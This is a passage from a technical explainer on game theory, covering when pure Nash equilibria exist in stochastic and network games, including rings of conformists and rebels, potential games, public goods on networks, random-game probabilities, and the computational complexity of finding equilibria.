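With chance moves, the argument from guaranteed levels still produces a pure equilibrium. A player who makes a wrong move may get lucky, but cannot raise their expected payoff above what they could have guaranteed. Stationary equilibria are harder to obtain. Thuijsman and Raghavan, whose model allows chance moves, give a two-player game that has no stationary epsilon-equilibrium for any positive epsilon.

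Chance moves also remove the protection that win-or-lose goals provide, because a player's probability of winning can then lie between 0 and 1. For example, we can add coin tosses to the game on *w* and *z*. Player 2 wins at *a3*, wins or loses by a coin toss at *a2*, and loses if play never ends. Player 3 wins if play never ends, wins or loses by a coin toss at *a3*, and loses at *a2*. These probabilities of winning, 1, 1/2 and 0, rank the outcomes as each player did in the original game. If another coin toss decides whether the token starts at *w* or *z*, there is no stationary equilibrium with fresh draws, for the reasons given in "What randomising restores and what it does not". Alluwaym and colleagues note that such failures also occur when all players have reachability goals, or when all have safety goals.

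Asadi and colleagues remark that the equilibria produced by existence proofs often give all players bad results, so a natural question is whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a chosen range. Brice (2025) proves in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that, without chance moves, this question is NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria when players care about their average payment per move. An algorithm can always solve an NP-complete problem, though it may take a very long time. With chance moves and unlimited memory, no algorithm can answer the question for every game, even if only the terminals have payoffs and the players use pure strategies.

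Restricting players to stationary strategies makes the question decidable again, but the strategies can be impractical. With four players, the required probabilities may be irrational. Asadi and colleagues construct five-player games in which the required probabilities must be double-exponentially small, so writing them as fractions takes exponentially many digits. If players accept a small error in both the equilibrium and the payoff limits, much shorter descriptions of the strategies are enough.

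## Networks of players: when a pure equilibrium is missing

Players in a network game act only once, so play always ends and there is no history to remember. The game can still lack a pure equilibrium, as matching pennies does.

### Who influences whom

Each player in a network game has finitely many actions. In the influence graph, an arrow from Ann to Bob means that Ann's action can affect Bob's payoff. (The arrows point the other way in the 2026 paper on games of bounded width, mentioned in the first section.) Kearns and colleagues use lines without a direction, each equivalent to two opposite arrows. They note that we can represent any game with simultaneous moves in this form by joining everyone to everyone, so the graph is informative only if some links are missing.

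The simplest examples have two actions, 0 and 1, and two types of player. A conformist wants to copy another player, and a rebel wants to differ. If the player watches only one other person, these are the payoffs:

| | Other player chooses 0 | Other player chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conformist chooses 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Conformist chooses 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Rebel chooses 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Rebel chooses 1** | 1 | 0 |

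### A ring of conformists and rebels

If the players form a one-way ring, in which each watches only the player before them, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the number of rebels is even.

To prove this, we choose an action for one player and go once round the ring, giving each player in turn the action they want. The action stays the same at every conformist and changes at every rebel. When we get back to the first player, we compare the action they now want with the one we chose. If the number of rebels is even, the changes cancel out, so the two actions agree and everyone is satisfied. If the number is odd, the two actions differ, whichever one we chose at the start. No other profile can be an equilibrium, because each player's action determines what the next player must do.

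A ring with an even number of rebels therefore has exactly two pure equilibria, one for each starting action. For example, four rebels can alternate between 0 and 1, but three cannot. A two-player ring with one conformist and one rebel is matching pennies.

If the players can randomise, a ring with an odd number of rebels has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone plays 0 and 1 with equal probability. This is an equilibrium because both actions are then equally good for everyone. There is no other, because if some player favoured one action even slightly, the next player would have a single best reply and would play it with certainty. So would the player after that, and so on round the ring until everyone, including the first player, used a pure strategy. This is impossible because the ring has no pure equilibrium.

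The probabilities depend on the payoffs. If a conformist gained 3 by matching a 1 and 1 by matching a 0, the player before them would have to choose 1 a quarter of the time to keep the conformist indifferent. The rest of the argument would stay the same.

This ring differs from the cycles in the earlier sections. In a deterministic graphical game, the token can go round a cycle, and the ring of three housemates has pure equilibria even though the job can circulate forever. In a network game nothing circulates, and the cycle is made up of constraints on the players' actions. *Statistical physics approach to graphical games* (Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina, 2011) describes a pure equilibrium this way, with one constraint per player, which holds if the player's action is a best reply to the neighbours' actions. On a ring with an odd number of rebels, we can satisfy everyone except one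 player of our choice, but never all of them. If the dissatisfied player switches, the next player becomes dissatisfied instead (see "Predicting agents when no pure equilibrium exists").

### Influence without cycles

If the influence graph has no directed cycle, a pure equilibrium exists for any payoffs and any number of actions. At least one player has no incoming arrows and can choose a best action without knowing what anyone else does. Each remaining player can then choose a best reply once everyone who influences them has chosen. Later choices don't affect that player's payoff, so every choice is still a best reply when all the players have chosen.

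No weaker condition on the graph alone guarantees a pure equilibrium. Suppose the graph has a directed cycle and each player has at least two actions. We can make one player on the cycle a rebel and the others conformists, and let them all ignore everyone outside the cycle. If a player has more than two actions, we make the extra ones unattractive. The players on the cycle then have no pure equilibrium, whatever the players outside it do. Small influences along the other arrows would not change this, because every player on the cycle strictly prefers one action to the other.

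An undirected tree does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Its lines form no cycle, but each line stands for two opposite arrows, which form a cycle of two players. The smallest example is matching pennies, which has two players joined by a single line.

Equilibria are easier to find when the network is a tree. The algorithm by Kearns and colleagues starts at the leaves and works towards the root, recording which strategies of neighbouring players are compatible. Nash's theorem ensures that at least one combination remains at the root if players can randomise, but there may be none if they cannot.

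### Potential games

Some games have a pure equilibrium even though their influence graphs are full of cycles. An exact potential game, a concept that Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996, has a single function of the profile called the potential. Whenever one player changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the potential is highest at one of them. That profile is a pure equilibrium, because any player's gain from switching would raise the potential further. These games also have no improvement cycles, since every profitable switch raises the potential, so it cannot return to its starting value.

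Suppose every player in an undirected network is a conformist, whose payoff is the number of neighbours playing the same action. The number of lines joining players with the same action is then a potential. If Ann switches and matches two more neighbours than before, her payoff and this number both rise by two. If every player is instead a rebel, whose payoff is the number of neighbours playing a different action, the number of lines joining players with different actions is a potential.

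The argument requires links that work in both directions. Three rebels on an undirected ring have a pure equilibrium in which two play 0 and one plays 1. Each player who plays 0 has one neighbour who matches and one who differs, and switching would not change that. On a one-way ring, the same three rebels have no pure equilibrium. A rebel who switches there to differ from the player before may end up matching the player after, so the number of non-matching links need not rise.

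The potential also fails if a link joins a conformist and a rebel, because the conformist gains when their actions match and the rebel loses. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (2012) studies undirected networks with both types and two actions. It notes that there is always an equilibrium in which every player chooses each action with probability one half, but a pure equilibrium may not exist.

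### Keeping conformists and rebels apart

Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, add stubborn players, who always play the same action, and allow more than two actions. They prove that an undirected network has a pure equilibrium if either of these conditions holds:

- no line joins a conformist and a rebel;
- for some action *a*, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are conformists or stubborn players who always play *a*.

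Under the first condition, we can treat the conformists and the rebels as playing two separate games, each with a potential. Under the second, we let all the conformists play *a*. None of them can gain by switching, whatever the rebels do, so we can treat them as stubborn. The remaining game among the rebels has a potential. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) gives a similar result for two actions, provided that the conformists form a cohesive group.

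Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, add a third condition for games with two actions. It must be possible to divide the rebels into a group that plays 0 and a group that plays 1, so that at least half of each rebel's neighbours are either rebels in the other group or stubborn players who always play the other group's action. We can then fix the rebels' actions as if they were stubborn, which leaves the conformists playing a potential game.

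Many other games can be reduced to these three types. In one class of games, players on an undirected network each choose one of two actions and add up the payoffs from a separate two-player game with each neighbour. Players may have different payoff tables. Cao and colleagues show that we can turn every such game into one with only conformists, rebels and stubborn players, without changing its pure equilibria. For example, suppose Ann has three neighbours and wants to play 0 only if all three do. We can make her an ordinary conformist by giving her two extra neighbours who always play 1. If all three original neighbours play 0, they outnumber the extra two, but if any of them plays 1, most of her neighbours play 1.

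### Networks where they meet

If every line joins a conformist and a rebel, Pei and colleagues can rule out most pure equilibria by counting. Suppose there are *m* actions. Some action is played by at least 1/*m* of a conformist's neighbours, so in a pure equilibrium every conformist matches at least that share of their neighbours. Similarly, every rebel matches at most 1/*m* of theirs. Every line has one conformist end and one rebel end, so adding up over the conformists shows that at least 1/*m* of all lines match, and adding up over the rebels shows that at most 1/*m* do. Both hold only if each player's neighbours divide equally among the *m* actions, so a pure equilibrium requires every player's number of neighbours to be a multiple of *m*.

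No tree meets this condition, because its leaves have only one neighbour. So if conformists and rebels alternate on an undirected tree, there is never a pure equilibrium, regardless of the size of the tree or the number of actions.

An undirected ring of four players, alternating between conformists and rebels, has a pure equilibrium when there are two actions. One conformist and one rebel play 0 and the others play 1, so everyone has one neighbour playing each action and nobody gains by switching. With a third action, there is no pure equilibrium, because each rebel can always avoid matching either neighbour. The conformists then match nobody, and each would gain by copying a rebel.

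Pei and colleagues show that this is the only obstacle on undirected lines and rings when there are at least three actions. A pure equilibrium exists there exactly when every conformist has a neighbour who is a conformist or stubborn. On trees, this condition is necessary if there are more actions than any player has neighbours, but it is not sufficient. For example, in a game with four actions, *a* to *d*, a conformist has two stubborn neighbours who play *a* and *b*, a rebel has two who play *c* and *d*, and the conformist and the rebel are also neighbours. The rebel must choose *a* or *b* to avoid *c* and *d*. The conformist then has two neighbours playing that action and copies it, so the rebel prefers the other.

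On a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone, a game with two actions and no stubborn players has a pure equilibrium exactly when the conformists outnumber the rebels or the total number of players is odd. If the conformists outnumber the rebels, all the conformists can play 0 and all the rebels 1. If they do not but the total is odd, we can divide the players as evenly as possible between the two actions, with all the conformists in the larger group. Players in the larger group have equally many neighbours playing each action, so none of them gains by switching. The smaller group contains only rebels, who prefer to be in the minority and so have no reason to switch either.

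There is no pure equilibrium if the total number of players is even and at least half of them are rebels. An equal split fails because every conformist would gain by switching. An unequal split fails because every rebel wants to be in the smaller group, which can't hold them all. Matching pennies is the case with one player of each type. Adding a second rebel makes the total odd and creates a pure equilibrium, but adding a third removes it again.

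A single pair of neighbours can rule out a pure equilibrium for a whole network. Suppose a conformist and a rebel are neighbours, and each one's other neighbours are all stubborn, half playing one action and half the other. The stubborn neighbours' influences cancel out, so the pair plays a version of matching pennies that nobody else can affect. The section "How often a pure equilibrium is missing and how hard it is to tell" covers how likely a large random network is to contain such a pair.

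### When higher actions encourage higher actions

A pure equilibrium also always exists, on directed and undirected networks alike, if each player can rank their actions from low to high and higher actions become more attractive relative to lower ones whenever others raise their actions. Economists call this strategic complements. For example, a messaging app becomes more useful as more of a person's contacts join it.

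To find a pure equilibrium, we start with everyone at their lowest action. As long as some player can gain by switching, we let that player move to a best reply. Players only move up, because each player's last choice was at least as good as any lower action when they made it, and the others have only moved up since, which makes lower actions no more attractive. There are finitely many actions, so the moves must stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

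A ring of conformists is an example, with 0 as the low action and 1 as the high one. A ring with an even number of rebels becomes an example if we rename some players' actions. Swapping the names of one player's two actions changes the type of that player and the next one, because matching becomes mismatching for both, and vice versa. If we do this for every player from one rebel up to the one just before the next rebel, both rebels become conformists. Repeating this for each pair of rebels leaves a ring of conformists. If the number of rebels is odd, one rebel always remains, which is enough to prevent a pure equilibrium.

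In the opposite case, called strategic substitutes, a player finds higher actions less attractive when others take higher actions. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) points out that this case has no comparable general theory. Undirected networks of rebels with two actions do have pure equilibria, but their form depends heavily on the network.

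### Public goods

A public good gives people a reason to do the opposite of their neighbours, because nobody wants to pay for something a neighbour already provides. Suppose each player can buy a tool that all their neighbours can borrow. Access to one tool is worth 1, access to a second adds nothing, and buying one costs *c* < 1. A player therefore wants to buy exactly when no neighbour does.

On an undirected network, a profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when the buyers form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two buyers are neighbours and everyone else has a neighbour who buys. If two buyers were neighbours, either could save the cost by not buying, and a player who neither bought nor had a neighbour who did would gain by buying. Such a set always exists, because we can build one by going through the players in any order and letting each one buy unless a neighbour already does.

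The equilibria can differ greatly in cost. If one person has five friends who do not know each other, that person can buy one tool for all six, or the five friends can each buy their own.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, study contributions of any size and find that every social network has a specialised equilibrium, in which some people contribute and others free ride. In many networks, every equilibrium is specialised. The contributors in a specialised equilibrium again form a maximal independent set. Kundu (2021) extends this to several goods, with a separate maximal independent set of contributors for each good. Gerke, Gutin and colleagues (2019), in *Public goods in networks with constraints on sharing*, prove that specialised pure equilibria still exist if each contributor can share with only some of their neighbours.

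### When the benefits go one way

Some benefits flow in only one direction. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021) give two examples in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*. Clean air helps only the cities downwind, and a driver can pick up a colleague who lives on the way to work but could not get a lift in return. We can draw an arrow from each player to everyone who benefits if that player buys.

On a one-way ring, each player now wants to buy exactly when the player before does not, so everyone is in effect a rebel. A ring with an odd number of players therefore has no pure equilibrium. In its only mixed equilibrium, everyone buys with probability 1 − *c*. A player who does not buy then has probability *c* of going without, and the expected loss equals the cost of buying.

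On any directed network, the buyers in a pure equilibrium form a kernel, meaning that no arrow joins two buyers and everyone else has an arrow coming in from a buyer. A kernel exists if the network has no one-way ring with an odd number of players. To find one, we take a strongly connected component that no arrow enters from outside. If it is a single player, that player buys. Otherwise, because all its one-way rings are even, we can divide its players into two groups so that every arrow inside the component connects players in different groups. One group buys, and the other benefits. Players elsewhere who benefit from these buyers do not buy either. We then set all these players aside and repeat with the rest.

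A network with an odd ring can still have a pure equilibrium. Suppose a fourth player, whom nobody supplies, has an arrow to one member of a ring of three. The fourth player buys, so that member does not. The next member then buys, and the last one benefits from that purchase and does not buy. Making a one-way link mutual also never destroys a pure equilibrium, because no two buyers were linked before the change and none are linked after it.

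Papadimitriou and Peng also consider goods for which a second or third unit may still be worth something. They find three kinds of benefit for which a fast method settles whether a pure equilibrium exists:

- **Flat:** the first unit is not worth its price, so nobody buying is an equilibrium.
- **Steep:** every further unit is worth its price, so everyone buying is an equilibrium.
- **Alternating:** the first, third and fifth units are worth their price, and so on, but the second, fourth and sixth are not. A player then buys exactly when an even number of their suppliers do.

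With alternating benefits, a pure equilibrium may not exist, but we can check by solving a system of equations. Let *s* be 1 for a player who buys and 0 for one who does not. In a pure equilibrium, each player's *s* plus those of their suppliers must be odd, which gives one equation per player. On a one-way ring, each *s* appears in two equations, so these sums add up to an even number. Odd numbers add up to an even number only if there is an even number of them, so a ring with an odd number of players has no pure equilibrium.

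The problem disappears if players can contribute any amount and only the total matters. Suppose each member of a one-way ring of three wants their own contribution and the previous player's to add up to 1. If everyone contributes 1/2, nobody has a reason to change. Papadimitriou and Peng explain that such games have a pure equilibrium on every directed network, because each player's best contribution changes continuously with the others' contributions. But Bayer, Kozics and Szöke warn in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* that players who keep adjusting their contributions may never reach it.

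This equilibrium is not specialised, because everyone makes a partial contribution. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that specialised equilibria of such games correspond to kernels, so the ring of three, which has no kernel, has no specialised equilibrium. Divisible contributions do not guarantee a pure equilibrium if players benefit only from the largest contribution within reach. In a pure equilibrium, each player would then provide either the full amount or nothing, and no such equilibrium exists on an odd ring.

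### Sharing with a limited number of people

*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which only a limited number of people can benefit from each purchase. A player who buys must also choose whom to share with, as when a streaming service limits the number of users per account.

Suppose each buyer can share with only one person. A buyer's payoff does not depend on who that person is, so we can fix everyone's choice in advance. If nobody has chosen Ann, she has to buy, and the person she has chosen does not. We set both aside and look for another player whom nobody among the rest has chosen. When no such player is left, any remaining players form separate one-way rings. On a ring with an even number of players, every second player can buy. On an odd ring, this is impossible, but everyone can buy with probability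 1 − *c*. The method therefore always finds a mixed equilibrium, and it finds a pure one if we can fix the choices so that no odd ring remains.

Deligkas and colleagues use this idea to prove that a pure equilibrium exists in each of these cases:

- the network has no one-way rings;
- we can divide the players into two groups so that every arrow goes from one group to the other;
- every strongly connected component without exits is a single player or contains a one-way ring with an even number of players.

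If the whole network is strongly connected and has at least two players, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when some strongly connected part of the network has an even number of players. This part does not need to contain an even ring. For example, suppose Ann can share with Bob or Claire, both of them can share only with Dan, and Dan can share only with Ann. Both one-way rings have three players, but the whole network has four. If Ann buys and shares with Bob, and Claire buys and shares with Dan, nobody gains by switching.

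The condition about components without exits no longer works if buyers can share with two people. Suppose four players sit in a circle and each can share with the next two. With a limit of one, the first player can buy for the second and the third for the fourth. With a limit of two, a buyer has to share with both of the next two players. If the first player buys, the second and third don't, so the fourth has no supplier and must buy. But this also supplies the first player, who would then rather not buy. The same happens whichever player we start with, so raising the limit from one to two leaves the game without a pure equilibrium.

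## How often a pure equilibrium is missing and how hard it is to tell

An odd ring of rebels is an example of a network game with no pure equilibrium. To measure how often this happens, researchers usually draw every payoff independently at random from a continuous distribution and calculate the probability that the game has no pure equilibrium. Ties then have probability zero, so each player has exactly one best reply to whatever the others do, and every action is equally likely to be that reply.

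### Small random games

With two players and two actions each, a player's best replies follow one of four equally likely patterns: always play 0, always play 1, copy the other player, or do the opposite. This gives 16 combinations for the two players. If either player always plays the same action, the other's best reply to it produces an equilibrium. If both copy or both do the opposite, there are two equilibria. There is no pure equilibrium only when one copies and the other does the opposite, as in matching pennies. This happens in 2 of the 16 combinations, so the probability that a pure equilibrium is missing is 1/8.

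On a one-way ring of *n* players with two actions each, a pure equilibrium exists if any player ignores the player before, because the others can reply in turn round the ring. Each player ignores the one before with probability 1/2, so the probability that nobody does is 1/2^*n*. Everyone is then a conformist or a rebel, and there is no pure equilibrium if the number of rebels is odd, which happens half the time. The probability of having no pure equilibrium is therefore 1/2^(*n*+1), which is 1/8 for two players and 1/2,048 for ten.

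A pure equilibrium is more likely to be missing when players have more strategies. If two players have *m* strategies each, the probability of having no pure equilibrium is 12.5% for *m* = 2, about 21% for *m* = 3 and about 33% for *m* = 10. The average number of pure equilibria is 1 for every *m*, because each of the *m*² profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/*m*².

As *m* grows, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which describes how many events occur when there are many chances for one but each is very unlikely. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more. Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011) trace the history of this result in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman studied two players in 1968, Dresher extended their work to any number of players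 in 1970, and Powers and Stanford later established the Poisson limit. The same limit applies when each player has only two actions and the number of players grows, provided that each player's payoff depends on all the others.

### How the network matters

Daskalakis and colleagues study games in which players have fewer neighbours, each player has two actions, and all links work in both directions. The average number of pure equilibria is 1 on every network, because each of the 2^*n* profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/2^*n*. But these equilibria may be concentrated in a few games.

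Suppose 100 players form 50 separate pairs. Each pair has a pure equilibrium with probability 7/8, and the whole game has one only if all 50 pairs do. The probability of this is (7/8)^50, or about 0.13%. The average number of pure equilibria per game is still 1, so the games that have any have nearly 800 on average.

A pair can cause the same problem inside a larger network if its members play matching pennies with each other whatever their other neighbours do. The probability of this is 1/8 if they have no other neighbours, 1/128 if each has one other neighbour, and 1/32,768 if each has two, assuming they have no neighbours in common. A large network has many pairs in which this could happen. A two-way ring of 1,000 players contains 500 pairs that don't overlap, and the probability that none of them plays matching pennies in this way is (127/128)^500, or about 2%, so at most 2% of random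 games on this ring have a pure equilibrium. On a one-way ring of the same size, nearly all random games have one, because no two players influence each other directly.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the probability of a pure equilibrium falls exponentially with the number of players on lines, grids and other connected networks with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per player.

They also consider random networks, in which each pair of players is linked independently with the same probability. The table shows how the average number of neighbours affects the probability of a pure equilibrium when the number of players, *n*, is very large. Here ln *n* is the natural logarithm of *n*.

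| Average number of neighbours | Probability of a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| *c*/*n*, or about *c*/2 links in the whole network | approaches e^(−*c*/16) |
| well above 1/*n*, but below ½ ln *n* | approaches 0 |
| between ½ ln *n* and 2 ln *n* | left open |
| above 2 ln *n* | approaches 63% |

Adding links to an empty network therefore first destroys pure equilibria and later brings them back. For a million players, ½ ln *n* is about 7 and 2 ln *n* is about 28.

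In the first row, the few links almost never share a player, and each is matching pennies with probability 1/8. The second row depends on pairs of players who are linked only to each other. If a million players have five neighbours on average, there are about 113 such pairs, and about 14 of them are expected to play matching pennies. The chance that none does is less than one in a million. These pairs disappear when the average exceeds ½ ln *n*.

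In the last row, the number of equilibria again approaches the Poisson distribution. Whether one profile is an equilibrium is independent of whether another is, unless some player's neighbours all act the same way in both, which gives that player the same best reply in both. As players have more neighbours, fewer pairs of profiles are dependent in this way, so the equilibria behave more like independent rare events.

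### What independent payoffs leave out

Independent payoffs assume that players' interests are unrelated. In a two-player game with two actions each, the probability that there is no pure equilibrium is 0 if both players always receive the same payoff, because the cell with the highest payoff is then an equilibrium. It is 1/8 if their payoffs are independent, and 1/3 if one player's gain is the other's loss. (With opposed interests, there is no pure equilibrium exactly when the two highest payoffs to player 1 lie on a diagonal of the table, as in 2 of the 6 possible pairs of cells.)

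The gap widens in larger games. When each player has ten strategies, a pure equilibrium exists in every game with common payoffs, in about 67% of games with independent payoffs, and in only about one in 9,200 games with opposed payoffs. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (2024) notes that research on random two-player games began with opposed interests.

Ties also affect how many pure equilibria a game has. Suppose each player has two actions and is indifferent between them with probability *p* for any given choice of actions by the others. A player then has no reason to deviate from a given profile with probability (1 + *p*)/2, so the average number of pure equilibria among *n* players is (1 + *p*)^*n*. For 50 players and *p* = 0.1, this is about 117. In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) show that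 in games of this kind with many players, the number of equilibria grows quickly, and that if ties are fairly rare, players who keep switching to best replies almost always reach one.

Random payoffs also almost never produce the regular patterns that guarantee a pure equilibrium, such as a large network made up entirely of conformists. The 37% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular kind of real situation.

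For games with a token, a natural way to measure how often a pure equilibrium is missing is to fix the graph and draw the players' rankings at random. On the graph of the seven-position game, 8 combinations of strict rankings leave no pure equilibrium, about 0.06% of the total. For a simultaneous-move game with three players, the same numbers of strategies and independent random payoffs, the figure would be about 28%. One reason for the difference is that the token game's sixteen profiles have only four different outcomes, so a player's preference between two outcomes determines many comparisons between profiles. Even 0.06% may be too high for a typical graph of this size, since Boros and colleagues picked this one because it has a counterexample. For two-player graphs and play-once games, the figure is zero.

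### Checking one profile and searching them all

To check whether a profile is a pure equilibrium, we see whether any player has a better action given what the neighbours do. With thirty players and two actions each, this takes thirty comparisons. Games with a token are also easy to check. For each player, we keep the other players' arrows fixed and see which outcomes that player can reach.

Finding an equilibrium is harder, because thirty players with two actions each have more than a billion profiles. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, prove that deciding whether a network game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if each player has at most three neighbours and three actions. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that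 one exists. If the input is a full payoff table, the search is easy, but only because the table already lists every profile.

The proof translates logical formulas into games. A formula such as "(*X* or *Y*) and (not *X* or *Z*)" is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes it true, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is a standard NP-complete problem. In the simplest version, each variable has a player who chooses true or false and gets the same payoff either way. Two more players, a checker and a partner, have two actions each. The partner always wants to copy the checker.

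- If the variable players have made the formula true, the checker prefers one particular action whatever the partner does. The partner copies it, and this is an equilibrium.
- If they have made the formula false, the checker wants to do the opposite of the partner. The two then play matching pennies, so there is no equilibrium.

The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

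The checker has to observe every variable, so this network is not sparse. Gottlob and colleagues' sparse version has a separate player for each clause (one of the parts joined by "and"). They use formulas in which each clause has at most three variables and each variable appears in at most three clauses, so no player has more than three neighbours. Every player can play true, false or a third action, "undecided". If a clause is true, its player is happy to play true. If it is false, its player prefers undecided, which makes the clause's variable players prefer undecided too. The clause player then prefers false, which makes the variable players prefer true or false again, and the cycle repeats.

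According to *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, a later proof by Schoenebeck and Vadhan shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists remains NP-complete even when each player has only two actions and at most three neighbours.

NP-completeness describes the difficulty of the worst cases, and random games are often much easier. For random games with few neighbours per player, Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm looks for two neighbouring players who are playing matching pennies with each other, whatever everyone else does. Such a pair is a short proof that no pure equilibrium exists, and large random games on sparse networks nearly always contain such a pair.

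Allowing players to randomise guarantees an equilibrium, but it can still be hard to tell whether a particular kind of equilibrium exists. Greco and Scarcello (2012), in *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games*, prove that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem) to decide whether a network game has a mixed equilibrium that meets a single condition on one player's action, such as the player choosing that action with certainty. This is true even if every player has only two actions.

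### Networks that resemble trees

Some networks allow a much faster search. It starts by listing, for each player, every combination of the player's own action and the neighbours' actions in which the player's action is a best reply. A pure equilibrium has to match one combination on every list.

On a tree, we work from the leaves to the root, as in the algorithm by Kearns and colleagues, and delete the combinations that don't fit anything left on the lists below. If the root's list becomes empty, there is no pure equilibrium. Otherwise, we pick any combination left at the root and work back down, choosing matching combinations without having to undo a choice. This is fast only if the payoff tables are written out in full. In the game with the checker, the network is a tree, but the checker's table would be exponentially large.

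Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To define it, we put the players into overlapping groups, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree so that

- every player is in at least one bag, and any two linked players are together in at least one;
- the bags that contain any given player form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the arrangement is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest possible width. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, a two-way ring has treewidth 2, and a square grid with *k* players on each side has treewidth *k*. For a ring of four players numbered in order, we can use the bags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}.

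Dynamic programming processes one bag at a time, starting from the leaves. For each bag, it stores the combinations of actions that are compatible with everything already processed. The number of combinations depends on the size of the bag, not the number of players in the network, so the running time is polynomial if the treewidth and the number of neighbours are bounded.

Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, determine exactly which families of networks make it easy to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists, provided there is a fixed limit on how many others can influence each player. We first repeatedly remove any player who influences nobody still in the network, since such a player can always choose last. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a polynomial-time method exists for all games on a family of networks exactly when the networks left after this process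 have bounded treewidth. If a network has no directed cycles, the process removes everyone, so the problem is easy however large the network's original treewidth.

To prove that the other families are hard, Jiang and Safari had to build hard games on whatever network was left, whereas Gottlob and colleagues could choose a convenient one. Every remaining player influences someone, so following the arrows always leads to a cycle. Jiang and Safari give the players extra "failure" actions. If a player's neighbours do not encode part of a valid solution, the player has to fail, and failure spreads along the arrows to a cycle. The players on that cycle then act as a ring with exactly one rebel, which has no pure equilibrium.

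They also show that more families become easy if we know that some players have identical payoff tables.

### How much the search has to remember

Dynamic programming must check that a player is giving a best reply before dropping that player from the bags. The check depends on the actions of all the player's neighbours, who may never all be in the same bag. The standard method therefore stores the actions of every player in a bag and of all their neighbours.

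A 2015 paper by Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed that the neighbours' actions were unnecessary. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lampis and Lu disprove this with a four-player game. Players 1 and 4 don't care what happens. If they choose the same action, player 2 wants to copy player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 2. If they choose different actions, players 2 and 3 swap roles. Players 2 and 3 are therefore always playing matching pennies, so there is no pure equilibrium. But the 2015 algorithm can drop player 1 before it reaches player 4. It then has no record of whether they chose the same action, and wrongly reports that an equilibrium exists.

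Lampis and Lu also prove that no other algorithm can achieve the claimed running time, under the same assumption Jiang and Safari use. However, they reduce the amount of information the search has to store. The table compares the main factor in the running time when each player has at most α actions and at most Δ others affect each player's payoff. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and *w* is the relevant width.

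| Type of width | Main factor | With Δ = 3 | Is it the best possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth, standard method | α^((Δ+1)*w*) | α^(4*w*) | No |
| Treewidth, new method | α^(⌊2Δ/3+1⌋*w*) | α^(3*w*) | Unknown |
| Pathwidth | α^(⌊Δ/2+1⌋*w*) | α^(2*w*) | Probably, if Δ is odd |
| Cutwidth | α^*w* | α^*w* | Probably |

Pathwidth is like treewidth, except that the bags must form a line. For cutwidth, we put the players themselves in a line and count the arrows that cross the busiest gap. A network's pathwidth is never smaller than its treewidth, so a smaller multiple of *w* does not always mean a faster search.

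The saving for pathwidth comes from storing at most half of each player's neighbours. As we read the bags from left to right, we keep the neighbours who have already appeared while they are a minority. When they become a majority, we bring in the remaining neighbours early, check the player's best reply, and drop the earlier neighbours if no other player needs them. In a tree decomposition, three branches may meet at one bag, with a third of a player's neighbours in each direction, so the method may have to store two thirds of them.

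The word "probably" in the table refers to a conjecture about logical formulas. A standard method takes time that grows like 2^*w* to decide whether a formula of pathwidth *w* is satisfiable, and the conjecture is that no method can replace the 2 with a smaller number. Lampis and Lu prove that their cutwidth bound and their pathwidth bound for odd Δ of at least 3 can each be improved exactly when this conjecture is false. For treewidth, nobody knows whether the search has to store two thirds of the neighbours or whether half would be enough. Very few problems are harder for treewidth than for pathwidth, but Lampis and Lu suspect this is one.

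## Predicting agents when no pure equilibrium exists

If a game has no pure equilibrium, players who notice every profitable change never settle on one combination of actions. An analyst can still try to forecast how often each player takes each action, how often each combination occurs, or the order in which combinations occur. A mixed equilibrium gives a probability for each player's actions and, because the players randomise independently, for each combination, but it doesn't predict the order. Whether to trust its probabilities depends on why players would follow them.

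### What the probabilities could mean

The most literal reading of a mixed equilibrium is that players deliberately randomise. In matching pennies they have a good reason to do so. A player who shows heads at random half the time wins half the time on average whatever the opponent does, so the opponent gains nothing by studying that player's habits. But if the opponent also shows heads half the time, the player would do just as well by always showing heads. In every mixed equilibrium, players are likewise indifferent between the pure strategies they use, so they have no positive reason to keep to the equilibrium probabilities.

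The other players' payoffs determine a player's probabilities. In the mixed equilibrium of the seven-position game, player 3 moves from *z* to *w* with probability 1/12 because this makes player 1 indifferent between *v* and *z*. If player 1's payoffs changed slightly, player 3 would have to use a different probability, even though player 3's own payoffs had stayed the same.

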